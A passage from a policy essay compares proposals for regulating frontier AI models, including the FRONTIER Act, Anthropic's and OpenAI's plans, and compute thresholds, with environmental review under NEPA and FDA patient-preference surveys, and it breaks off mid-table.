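The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the government would have to show that it had adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

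This procedure would be fairer than the way Commerce suspended Claude Fable 5. The order would have to describe the danger and state what would end the suspension, whereas Anthropic said the letter it received gave no details. The bill would also make this procedure the only legal way for the federal government to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials couldn't use export controls instead.

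The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk only as one that is "present or impending", so one Secretary could apply the term to many models and another could wait until an attack was under way. If a verifier found that a model's risks outweighed its benefits but that the danger wasn't imminent, the developer could still release it.

### What the companies want

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, would have the government itself test the most capable models. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would evaluate each model before release and recommend safeguards. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but it would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

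Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that this rule would weaken the system just when CAISI is busiest, and suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. The problem is serious for a centre with about 30 staff, because a company could avoid a thorough test by releasing a model when several others were waiting.

Anthropic's position has changed several times. In June it asked Congress to require independent testing and let the government block or delay dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

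But Anthropic's draft bill, which it circulated in Congress and which leaked in October, was weaker. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce act first and defend its decision later, which makes more sense if a dangerous model is already in use. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. The company said that wording was too imprecise and promised to rewrite it.

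In late November, Amodei outlined a stronger law. Lifland (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test frontier models. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside each company, much as bank examiners do. The government could block a company from training a model, using it internally, or releasing it.

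Amodei also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Sixty days is about 43 working days, four times what METR had with Opus 5.5. The company could still release the model to the public during the wait, and the law would have to guarantee testers access on the first day.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers that hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 37 days, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Those estimates concern the speed of AI progress. Even a short wait could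 be useful for testing if evaluators were ready to start.

The proposals divide the five decisions as follows:

| Decision | Massachusetts Senate | FRONTIER Act | Amodei's outline | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The law, at least every 120 days | Congress, by computing power and company size | The law, when training or internal use begins | The government, for the most capable models |
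| Risk tolerance | The developer | Congress: benefits must outweigh risks | The government | The developer |
| Testing depth | The evaluator | The verifier, under a plan Commerce approves | Agencies or testers they license | CAISI, within a deadline |
| Judgement | The developer and the evaluator, separately | The verifier | The government | CAISI, which can only advise |
| Release decision | The developer | The developer, unless Commerce issues an emergency order | The developer, unless the government blocks the model | The developer |

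Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body. Such a body could write the common tests that all four plans need, but it couldn't hold back a model unless a law or agreement gave it that power.

### The trouble with counting operations

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually overestimated the computing power used to train them.

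Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that had trained one model above the threshold would still need a safety framework. But the framework would only have to cover models above that threshold, so it could leave out some of the most capable models in the world.

The gap will probably grow. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that AI algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today with about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The two-year figure is below even Europe's threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce must consider such advances when it reviews the act's threshold, but it may only raise the threshold, not lower it.

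A lower threshold would help for a while. Anthropic's June proposal used 10^25, the same threshold as Europe. But the chairs of the European code warned that hundreds of models could soon pass that level, far more than the available experts could test in depth.

Another option is to look at a company's finances, which accountants already check. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach, requiring a verifier only for companies that exceed both a revenue limit and a spending limit. A developer that had spent $20 billion on AI and earned $4 billion over three years wouldn't need one, however dangerous its models were.

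According to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei prefers thresholds based on what a model can do. He would let a government agency block models that reach a dangerous level of ability but lack matching safeguards. Such thresholds measure something much closer to the risk, but a developer that ran the first tests badly could avoid deeper ones.

OpenAI has suggested a simpler measure of ability called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model assigns a probability p to the word (or part of a word) that actually comes next. Then

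perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

If a model always gives the correct word a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8. If that probability rises to 1 in 4, its perplexity falls to 4. Testers can compute perplexity quickly, with little computing power and without giving the model any dangerous tasks. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders had in mind shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, but a regulator could also use perplexity as a trigger for testing.

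Kaplan objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could keep a model's perplexity above the limit while the model became more dangerous.

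The best trigger probably combines a low threshold for computing power or spending with quick capability tests. Companies above the threshold could be required to run the quick tests, and the results could determine which models need deeper ones. A company might understate its results, so the regulator should be able to repeat the quick tests, and to lower the threshold as well as raise it.

### Would verifiers become rubber stamps?

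A verifier that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, as Boeing's employees did when they certified aircraft for the FAA. The small market strengthens that incentive. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so a verifier that worked for all of them could lose a fifth of its income if one left. If several verifiers competed for those clients, a developer could choose the least demanding one.

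The FRONTIER Act would prevent developers from secretly editing a report before the government sees it. The Commerce Department could order a new assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings. It would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had warned about the problem. Congress would get an annual report on whether verifiers were independent.

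But these protections work only if Commerce looks for mistakes. Suppose a lenient verifier approves models that carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. There is about a 90% chance (0.99^10) that no catastrophe will happen in ten years, and the verifier will appear to have an excellent record. Commerce would have to repeat some assessments even when nothing seemed wrong.

The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they cause death or serious injury through wilful misconduct. Few organisations would take on the work if one mistake could make them liable for billions of dollars, but the protection removes one of the main reasons for a private verifier to be careful. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of Amodei's argument that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply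 with AI laws.

A better system would have developers pay into a common fund and the government assign the verifiers. Developers would still bear the cost, but they couldn't reward leniency. The Massachusetts provision is a step toward this because it requires the attorney general to provide or arrange other funding, if the legislature pays for it. Until such a system exists, developers could pay evaluators at market rates. The attorney general could also publish ratings of evaluators based partly on how often they had found real problems, which would make it harder for lenient evaluators to claim to be rigorous.

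### Too few experts

Trade groups opposed the Illinois audits because there were no certified auditors or agreed auditing methods. A state senator complained that nothing in the bill would stop his "next-door neighbor" from acting as an auditor, according to Capitol Wolf. Later amendments satisfied some of his Republican colleagues. The NYU centre calls the trade groups' argument weak because a legal requirement would give people a reason to train as auditors, and the profession might never develop without that demand.

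A law that arrives too early could create a group of underqualified verifiers whose approval means little. The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid this by delaying the duty to hire a verifier. The duty would begin a year after the Commerce Department licenses the first verifier with room for a client, and would never begin if nobody qualified.

Khan questions whether the country needs private verifiers. Governments usually rely on them when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, as with cloud-computing services, but there are only a few frontier developers. Government testers might be quicker to organise and more independent, and could use classified information. She accepts that a mix of government and private testing might make sense as the number of models grows.

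A government team would need the same scarce experts, though, and AI companies can pay them far more. Most people who know how to test these models have worked at the companies that build them, so Khan recommends conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period for staff who move between the government team and the companies. Private verifiers would need similar rules.

Fathom, which developed the idea of licensed verifiers, also thinks the science is far from ready. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, published in the Washington Examiner, a Fathom member writes that only a few independent laboratories are working on the problem. Competing verifiers might invent better tests than a single agency would, if they competed on quality rather than leniency. Government testers could help by checking some of the verifiers' work.

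### Who benefits from the rules?

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". Critics usually use this term to mean that large companies want expensive rules to keep out smaller competitors.

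The FRONTIER Act would be a poor way to protect large AI companies from smaller competitors, because only companies with billions of dollars in revenue would need a verifier and a start-up would face lighter duties. The largest companies also disagree about which rules they want, as they did in Massachusetts. A rule could still help Anthropic if the company already had the required staff and procedures and its competitors did not.

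Capture could also happen through the tests. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods with the companies it evaluates, using some of their measurements. Khan warns that a neutral law built on the industry's benchmarks would in effect be the industry's system. The government has to ask companies for help, but it could publish the methods, have outsiders check them and keep the final decision.

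Companies could also gain from the way a federal law replaces state laws. OpenAI wants a single national system, while Amodei wants a federal minimum that states can exceed in most areas. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from making their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks. Khan warned that under OpenAI's plan, state laws could end before the federal system was working, and the same could happen under this bill. It sets no delay before it overrides state laws, but it would give developers at least a year to publish a federal safety framework and longer to hire a verifier.

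## Environmental review

American AI bills mostly use computing power or company size to decide which models need deep testing, whereas under environmental law, officials match the depth of a study to the harm a project could do. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which dates from 1970, makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of the projects they build, fund or approve, such as railways, dams and power lines.

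### Three levels of review

The agency first asks whether a project is likely to have significant effects. The answer puts the project in one of three tiers.

| Tier | When the agency uses it | Share of reviews | Page limit | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The project is of a type that normally has no significant effect | About 95% | None | None |
| Environmental assessment | The agency foresees no significant effect, or doesn't know | Under 5% | 75 | 1 year |
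| Environmental impact statement | The agency foresees a significant effect | Under 1% | 150, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects | 2 years |

Congress added the page and time limits in 2023, and they appear in the current text of the law, the *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025). GAO, Congress's auditor, reported the shares, which are estimates from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the act.

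An exclusion usually takes days or weeks. An assessment is a short study that helps the agency determine whether the effects would be significant. If they wouldn't be, the agency publishes a "finding of no significant impact" and the review ends, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* explains. Otherwise the agency prepares a full statement.

Full statements are rare. Agencies make an estimated 50,000 decisions a year under the act, according to Ruple, Pleune and Heiny, but they finished 1,903 full statements between 2010 and 2024, which is about 127 a year, or one decision in 400. In *NEPA by the Numbers*, Zapatka and Landau (2026) found that 91% of about 32,000 reviews of energy projects were exclusions. Solar projects with more generating capacity were more likely to get a deeper review, so the tiers seem to work roughly as Congress intended.

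### How long a full statement takes

The median full environmental impact statement finished in 2024 took 2.2 years, down from 3.6 years in 2019, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). But 15 of the 1,903 statements in the report took between 13 and 14 years.

An agency that can't meet the two-year deadline may set a new one after consulting the project's sponsor, usually the company or local government that wants to build. The sponsor can ask a court to order the agency to finish, but the court can also allow more time. Wedeking (2025), writing for a legal foundation that supports business, argues that these exceptions leave the deadline with little effect. Since July 2025, sponsors have been able to get a full statement within a year by paying 125% of its expected cost.

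The page limits have had a modest effect. Zapatka and Landau found that 35% of energy impact statements still exceeded 300 pages after the 2023 reform. Appendices don't count towards the limit, so an agency can shorten a statement by moving material into them. Like the 30-day maximum in the 2026 executive order on AI, a page limit caps the work without specifying what reviewers should find out.

### Who decides how deep the study goes

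| Decision | Who makes it under the act |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Congress limits the act to major federal actions, and the agency chooses the tier |
| Risk tolerance | Nobody has to set one |
| Depth of study | The lead agency, after hearing from the public |
| Judgement | The lead agency, though a court can find its reasoning unreasonable |
| Approval of the project | The agency with legal power over it |

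If several agencies are involved, a lead agency chooses which effects and alternatives to study and in how much detail, a step known as scoping. When it announces a full statement, it must ask the public for comments on the likely effects and for any relevant studies. Someone who lives near the site can then mention a spring or a nesting colony before the work starts. Agencies have usually also published a draft and taken a second round of comments on it.

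The sponsor may write the document under the agency's supervision. This looks a lot like the FAA letting Boeing's staff do certification work, with the same risk that the sponsor will play down the damage. But the agency must evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for it. The public can also read it, whereas nobody outside Boeing and the FAA could read the safety assessment of MCAS before the crashes.

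People who object to a review can sue, and for decades judges disagreed about how closely to check the agency's choices.

### The Utah railway case

In 2020 a group of seven Utah counties asked the Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, for permission to build 88 miles of track. The line would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin, on its way to refineries on the Gulf Coast and elsewhere. The board published a draft statement, held six public meetings and received more than 1,900 comments. Its final statement, at more than 3,600 pages, covered wetlands, air pollution and the movement of big game, among other things. The board noted in it that the railway could lead to more drilling in Utah and more refining in Louisiana and Texas, but didn't fully analyse either. It approved the line in December 2021.

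A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued. In 2023 a federal appeals court threw out the approval, ruling that the extra drilling and refining were foreseeable and the board should have studied them properly. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* in May 2025. All eight justices who took part agreed on the result.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, told judges to defer to agencies on the "depth and breadth" of a review as long as their choices are reasonable. He also held that the board had no duty to study the drilling and refining, which were separate projects it had no power to regulate. Before a court cancels a project over a gap in the statement, it needs some reason to think the agency might have said no if it had known more.

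According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the other three justices, criticised the majority for relying on policy considerations. She reached the same result on a narrower ground. In her view, the board couldn't lawfully reject a railway because of what other people would do with the oil, so studying those effects could not have changed its decision.

The argument for deference is that the agency knows more than a judge about which facts would help it decide. Strict courts also encourage padding. According to Kavanaugh, agencies that feared lawsuits took ever more time and wrote ever longer statements. One statement ran to 3,600 pages, which seems like more than anyone needed to decide about 88 miles of track.

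But deference lets an agency that already wants to approve a project draw the study's boundary to exclude the worst damage. Lazarus (2025), in *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta*, fears that the Court's reasoning here and in other recent cases could contribute to a broader unravelling of environmental law. A commentary from ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers, predicts far fewer full statements, although agencies remain free to study more than the minimum.

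The result itself was unsurprising. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which supports the decision, notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled in favour of anyone challenging a review under the act. Lower courts had set the stricter standards.

### The end of the common rules

For more than 40 years, regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality governed how every agency carried out these reviews. In late 2024 a federal appeals court held that the council had never had the authority to issue binding rules, because its power came from a 1977 presidential order and not from Congress. President Trump then revoked the 1977 order and told the council to propose withdrawing the regulations (Venable, 2026). The council did so in February 2025, and its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal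 final in January 2026.

Each agency now writes its own procedures. The council still issues guidance, but it isn't binding. Under the September 2025 version, agencies need to consider only the "proposed action at hand", according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026).

The old regulations required agencies to invite public comments on a draft, but the act itself requires only the request for comments at the start. Whether the public gets to see a draft may now depend on which agency is in charge.

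Congress may go further. On 19 November 2026, the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits (Geman, 2026, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*). To become law, it also needs House approval and the president's signature. Critics warn that the bill's shorter timelines and narrower access to the courts could reduce scrutiny of environmental harm (Jones, 2026, *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*).

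### Population and size thresholds in Europe

The European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment always requires a study for some projects, such as nuclear power stations and motorways. For a second list, which includes wind farms and flood defences, national governments decide whether to require one. They can look at each project individually, set thresholds, or do both. Annex III of the directive lists the criteria they must take into account, including the size of the population likely to be affected.

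That criterion covers everyone a project could harm, whether or not they use it. For a new runway, it would include people under the flight path who never fly. The European AI code also treats a model's reach as part of its risk, though it counts users among other things. Neither document gives a number. Annex III helps an official decide whether a project needs a study, but not how much deeper the study should be for a million people than for 10,000.

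Thresholds are quicker to apply than a list of criteria, but a government can set them so high that no project meets them. The Netherlands required a study for a dyke only if it was at least 5 kilometres long and had a cross-section of at least 250 square metres. Kraaijeveld, a contractor, challenged a plan to reinforce a smaller dyke because it would have cut the company off from the waterway it depended on. In 1996 the European Court of Justice ruled that a country may use size thresholds, but may not set them at a level that in practice exempts a whole class of projects in advance, unless all the exempted projects, taken together, are unlikely to have significant effects.

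AI laws need a rule like the Kraaijeveld principle. The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold already misses some of the most capable models. Under the principle, the Commerce Department would have to lower the threshold, but the bill as written doesn't allow that.

### Does public comment change anything?

*Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*, by Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues (2025), provides the best evidence that public comment influences environmental reviews. They examined 108 full impact statements from a 22-year period and found that comments led to substantive changes in 62% of cases. In 45 cases, the agency changed its plans for limiting environmental damage, and it credited public comments each time.

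Agencies like to show that they have listened, so they may credit commenters with changes they would have made anyway. Final statements also tend to read much like their drafts, and text analysis of statements for water and energy projects shows no real shift in emphasis between the two. But comments can change a project without changing the statement's emphasis. An agency could, for example, move a pipeline half a mile to protect a village's well and still spend the same number of pages on groundwater. Comments probably improve a fair number of projects, mostly in their details.

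In Germany, about 72% of the industrial approvals open to the public drew no participation, according to *Assessing project approval procedures as formalised forms of public participation*. Participation was much more common in planning procedures, largely because recognised environmental organisations routinely take part in them. *Public Comment Periods and Federal Environmental Impact Statements* reports that American citizens often feel disenfranchised throughout the process. The people who comment are those with time, expertise or a strong opinion, so their comments are useful for finding missing facts but don't reliably show how much risk the population would accept.

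### Delay, lawsuits and opponents with other aims

Nobody knows what these reviews cost overall, because GAO found that agencies don't routinely track it. The Department of Energy is an exception, and reported paying contractors $220 million for 38 full statements between 2003 and 2012, or about $5.8 million each. Project delays probably cost much more.

*Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) reviewed 1,499 court opinions from 13 years and found that 1 in 450 NEPA decisions led to a lawsuit. But that average includes a huge number of routine exclusions that nobody would challenge. Among major energy and transport projects that needed a full environmental impact statement and finished their reviews between 2010 and 2018, 28% faced a lawsuit before construction, as did nearly two-thirds of the solar projects.

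Opponents don't always sue to protect the environment. Kavanaugh complained that people had used the act to fight wind farms, solar farms and geothermal wells, and that some projects never start because of the expected delay. The Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, replies that reviews are rarely the main cause of delay, and that financing, staff shortages and supply chains also hold projects up. That may be true of the typical project, but the Utah counties' railway was approved in 2021 and was still waiting to start construction when the Supreme Court ruled.

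A selfish challenger can still be right, of course. Kraaijeveld wanted to protect its business, and it exposed a real gap in Dutch law.

AI companies would have even stronger reasons to misuse such a process. A model may lead for only a few months, so a rival could do serious commercial damage by winning a six-week delay in court. A safer design would let anyone submit evidence, require the regulator to publish a reply, and allow lawsuits only if the regulator had ignored its own procedure.

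### What AI regulators could borrow

The tiers would suit AI well. A regulator could list minor model changes that normally need no new tests, require a short study of anything it was unsure about, and reserve thorough testing for models that could do serious harm. The European code's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" already works a little like a categorical exclusion, but the developer decides whether its own model qualifies.

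The American rule for uncertain cases is especially useful. An agency that doesn't know whether a project's effects would be significant must do at least an assessment, unless the project falls into an excluded category. Under a similar rule, a developer that couldn't tell whether its model had crossed a biology threshold would have to keep testing. Anthropic has been in that position several times, and under its own policy it could decide that the model was below the threshold.

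Agencies can also avoid repeating work by studying a whole programme once and then writing shorter reviews of the individual projects. They can rely on the first analysis for five years unless important new information turns up. Zapatka and Landau found that the shorter statements took less time than ordinary ones, although they didn't count the time spent on the original study. A developer could similarly test one model thoroughly and then concentrate on what had changed in each new version. Five years would be far too long to rely on the original tests of an AI model, but about five months might be reasonable.

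Scoping would be easy to copy. Before testing began, the developer or the regulator would publish the list of risks to be covered and ask outsiders what was missing. If OpenAI had had to do this when it stopped tracking persuasion, someone would surely have objected. But the review should cover a wider range of harms than it did in the Utah case. There, the Supreme Court let the board ignore harm from other people's projects, such as oil wells and refineries, which at least have their own regulators. Most of the catastrophes that worry AI testers would also come through other people, using a model to build a weapon or attack a network.

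Agencies also have to publish their reasons for stopping at an assessment. The European code doesn't ask this of developers that use its exemption.

Other parts of the system would transfer badly. Even a quick full impact statement takes about a year, and an AI company may release several new models in that time. Public comment on every model would therefore be impractical, and it would make more sense to invite comments on the testing standard once or twice a year. The act also excuses agencies from doing new scientific research unless it is essential to the choice and reasonably quick and cheap. That works for a railway because biologists already know a lot about the animals it might disturb, such as sage grouse, but almost everything worth knowing about a new AI model has to come from new experiments.

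The biggest difference is that NEPA doesn't forbid harmful projects. An agency can report that a project would do terrible damage and approve it anyway. Kavanaugh called the act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". Other laws, such as the Clean Air Act and the Endangered Species Act, do set limits that a harmful project might violate, but AI has few limits of that kind. Under an AI law that copied only NEPA's review requirement, a developer could publish a careful study showing that its model helps people make nerve gas and still release the model.

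## Asking the people who bear the risk

Public comments on a project reveal little about how much risk the whole population would accept. Researchers can learn more by choosing a sample of people and asking them to weigh a risk against a benefit. The FDA did this with obese Americans, and in 2015 it took their answers into account when it approved a weight-loss device that had missed its targets in a clinical trial.

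### How the FDA measured patients' tolerance for risk

In 2012 the FDA told manufacturers that it might approve a medical device even if only a minority of the intended patients would accept its risks, as long as patients and doctors had the information to choose well. MDIC's *Patient Centered Benefit-Risk Project Report* (2015), from a partnership between the FDA, device makers and patient groups, quotes this guidance. To apply the guidance, the FDA needed a way to find out which risks patients would accept.

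Few people could say what chance of death they would accept in return for losing 30 pounds. The FDA therefore used a discrete-choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between two imaginary products. *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making* (Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2015) reports the results from 540 American adults with a body mass index of at least 30, the usual threshold for obesity.

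A planned version of the questionnaire, *Survey Instrument Screenshots*, asked each person eight questions like this one:

| | Device 1 | Device 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight loss | 20% of body weight | 30% of body weight |
| How long it lasts | 5 years | 5 years |
| Operation | Laparoscopic (keyhole) | Endoscopic |
| Chance of dying | None | 1% |
| Drugs for a related illness, such as diabetes | Same dose | Half the dose |
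| How long side effects last | No side effects | 1 month |
| Chance of going to hospital | None | 20%, without surgery |
| Diet | No sweets or foods that are hard to digest | Four hours between meals |

One answer reveals little, because the devices differ in so many ways. But with thousands of answers, a statistical model can estimate how much each feature matters. The model gives every device a score by adding up the weights of its features, and assumes that people usually prefer the higher score:

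chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose each percentage point of weight loss adds 0.08 to a device's score, and each percentage point of risk of death subtracts 0.5. A device with 20% weight loss and a 3% risk scores 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1. One with 10% weight loss and a 1% risk scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. About 45% of people would choose the first device. Researchers work backwards from people's choices to find the weights that fit them best.

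The maximum acceptable risk is the risk that cancels the benefit. With these invented weights, a patient would accept a risk of up to 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6% for a 10% weight loss. If the device also required an unpleasant diet that took 0.3 off the score, the maximum would fall to (0.8 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 1%.

The FDA's model let preference weights vary from person to person, so it could distinguish cautious patients from risk-tolerant ones. In an example from Ho and colleagues, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 0.01% chance of death to lose about 10% of body weight for five years.

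The 0.01% figure needs some caution because the smallest nonzero risk of death in the planned questionnaire was 1%, which is 100 times higher. If the final version used the same levels, the figure depends on an assumption about how people feel about risks between zero and 1%, which respondents weren't asked about. The planned version also described a 3% risk as "20 out of 1000", an error that could have distorted the answers if it wasn't corrected.

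### A device that missed its targets

The Maestro Rechargeable System is an implant that sends electrical pulses to the nerve between the brain and the stomach. Its maker, EnteroMedics, ran a trial with 239 people and assigned 77 of them to a sham version that didn't treat the nerve. After a year, the treated group had lost 24.4% of its excess weight and the sham group 15.9%, according to the FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM*. The difference was 8.5 percentage points, and the trial protocol called for at least 10. The device also missed its second target, because 52.5% of treated patients lost at least a fifth of their excess weight and the target was 55%.

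The patients began about 44 kilograms above a healthy weight, so the device itself accounted for less than 4 kilograms of weight loss. FDA's *Executive Summary for P130019 Maestro Obesity System* (2015) adds that quality of life improved by 20 points out of 100 with the device and by 18 with the sham, a difference that could easily be chance. But nobody died, and only 3.7% of the treated group had a serious complication that investigators linked to the device or its implantation. Including complications of general surgery, the figure was 8.6%.

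The FDA approved the device in January 2015. Its outside advisers had concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, partly because the weight loss seemed to last for 18 months. Drug Discovery and Development's *FDA Approves First of Kind Device for Obesity Treatment* (2015) reports that the agency also considered the survey, which showed that some patients would accept the risks for the weight loss they could expect. The FDA required the company to follow at least 100 patients for five more years. RTI International, whose health research unit worked on the survey, called this the first time that a patient-preference study had affected the approval of a new device.

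It's hard to know how much the survey mattered, since the advisers' support might have been enough without it. The survey also didn't closely match the trial. Ho and colleagues' example was a 10% weight loss lasting five years, but the FDA had only 18 months of results, and the device on its own reduced body weight by about 3%. The trial couldn't show that the risk of death was as low as 0.01%, either. None of the 233 people who received an implant died, but by the rule of three, that excludes only death rates above about 1.3%. EnteroMedics would have needed 30,000 patients to check 0.01% directly, so the FDA had to rely on what doctors already knew about similar operations.

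MDIC stresses that preference studies supplement the clinical evidence a company must provide and don't replace or reduce it. *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process* reports that by 2020 the FDA had used them in only five completed decisions on devices, partly because companies weren't sure how to design them. The agency published broader guidance in March 2026. Gebben explains in *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information over the Total Product Life Cycle* that patients' preferences can now also inform earlier steps, such as choosing which outcomes a trial should measure.

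The same month, the FDA issued final guidance that set fixed targets for weight-loss devices. Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes guidance on weight-loss devices* reports that a "weight loss" device should beat the control group by at least 5% of total body weight, whatever its level of risk. The agency will also consider several other factors, including patient preferences. The Maestro's 3% would fall short of the 5% target, so patient preferences would again have to help justify an exception.

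### AIDS patients who wanted drugs sooner

Consulting the people at risk doesn't always lead to more testing. In the 1980s, people with AIDS often died within two years of diagnosis, while a new drug could take much longer to reach the market. In October 1988, more than 1,000 protesters organised by the activist group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. They argued that a patient who would die before a trial ended had more to fear from waiting than from an unproven drug.

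The government gave way on several points. Under a "parallel track", first used in 1989, patients who couldn't join a trial could get an experimental drug while the trial went on. In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on early evidence, such as a change in a blood test, if it then runs further trials to confirm the benefit. Both changes kept the testing but moved some of it to after patients had access.

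Some activists later asked for more evidence. In 1993 Concorde, a large European trial, found that taking the drug AZT before symptoms appeared did not prolong life. The next year the Treatment Action Group, formed by former members of ACT UP, urged the FDA not to rush the approval of a new drug, saquinavir, before a larger trial. Other activists were furious. The sociologist Steven Epstein describes the split in *Impure Science* (1996). People who might die within months wanted the drug at once, while others feared spending years on drugs without learning which ones worked.

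A single survey in 1988 would have missed that change of mind, so a regulator that uses public preferences has to repeat its surveys as the evidence changes. The campaign also shows why surveys should mention benefits as well as dangers. If advanced AI could speed up the search for a cure, someone with an incurable disease might reasonably want less testing before release than a healthy person would.

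### What polls on AI have asked

Polls show strong support for safety rules. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters in the United States on 10 and 11 June 2026. Asked to choose between pairs of policies, they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 87% of British adults said they would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release.

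Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that two-thirds of them thought advanced AI was likely (a chance of at least 61%) to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards.

But voters can worry about AI without making it a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

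A regulator couldn't set a testing standard from any of these answers. Someone who wants developers to "prove" a model safe might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster or insist on 1 in a billion, and "proper safeguards" could mean almost anything. The questions also leave out what people would give up for more safety. Measuring that trade-off was the main strength of the FDA's survey.

Public deliberation might produce more considered answers, because participants hear evidence and question experts before they decide. So far, it has mostly dealt with questions other than safety testing. In October 2023, Stanford University ran a forum for Meta in which about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. In 2024, the Belgian government brought together 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss AI policy in general.

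A smaller exercise shows how much the choice of participants matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the event, the median attendee put the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 50%. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median afterwards was 70%. When AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023, their median was 5%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and citizens' assemblies choose their members by lot to avoid this kind of self-selection.

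Companies have some reason to seek the public's views, since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades them on it. The developer that scored zero for consultation also scored zero for justifying departures from the risk limits used in other industries.

### A tolerance, not a number of tests

Most people can't judge how many trials a model needs, but they can say whether they would wait longer for a useful product in return for a smaller chance of disaster. A choice experiment on AI might include a question like this:

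| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
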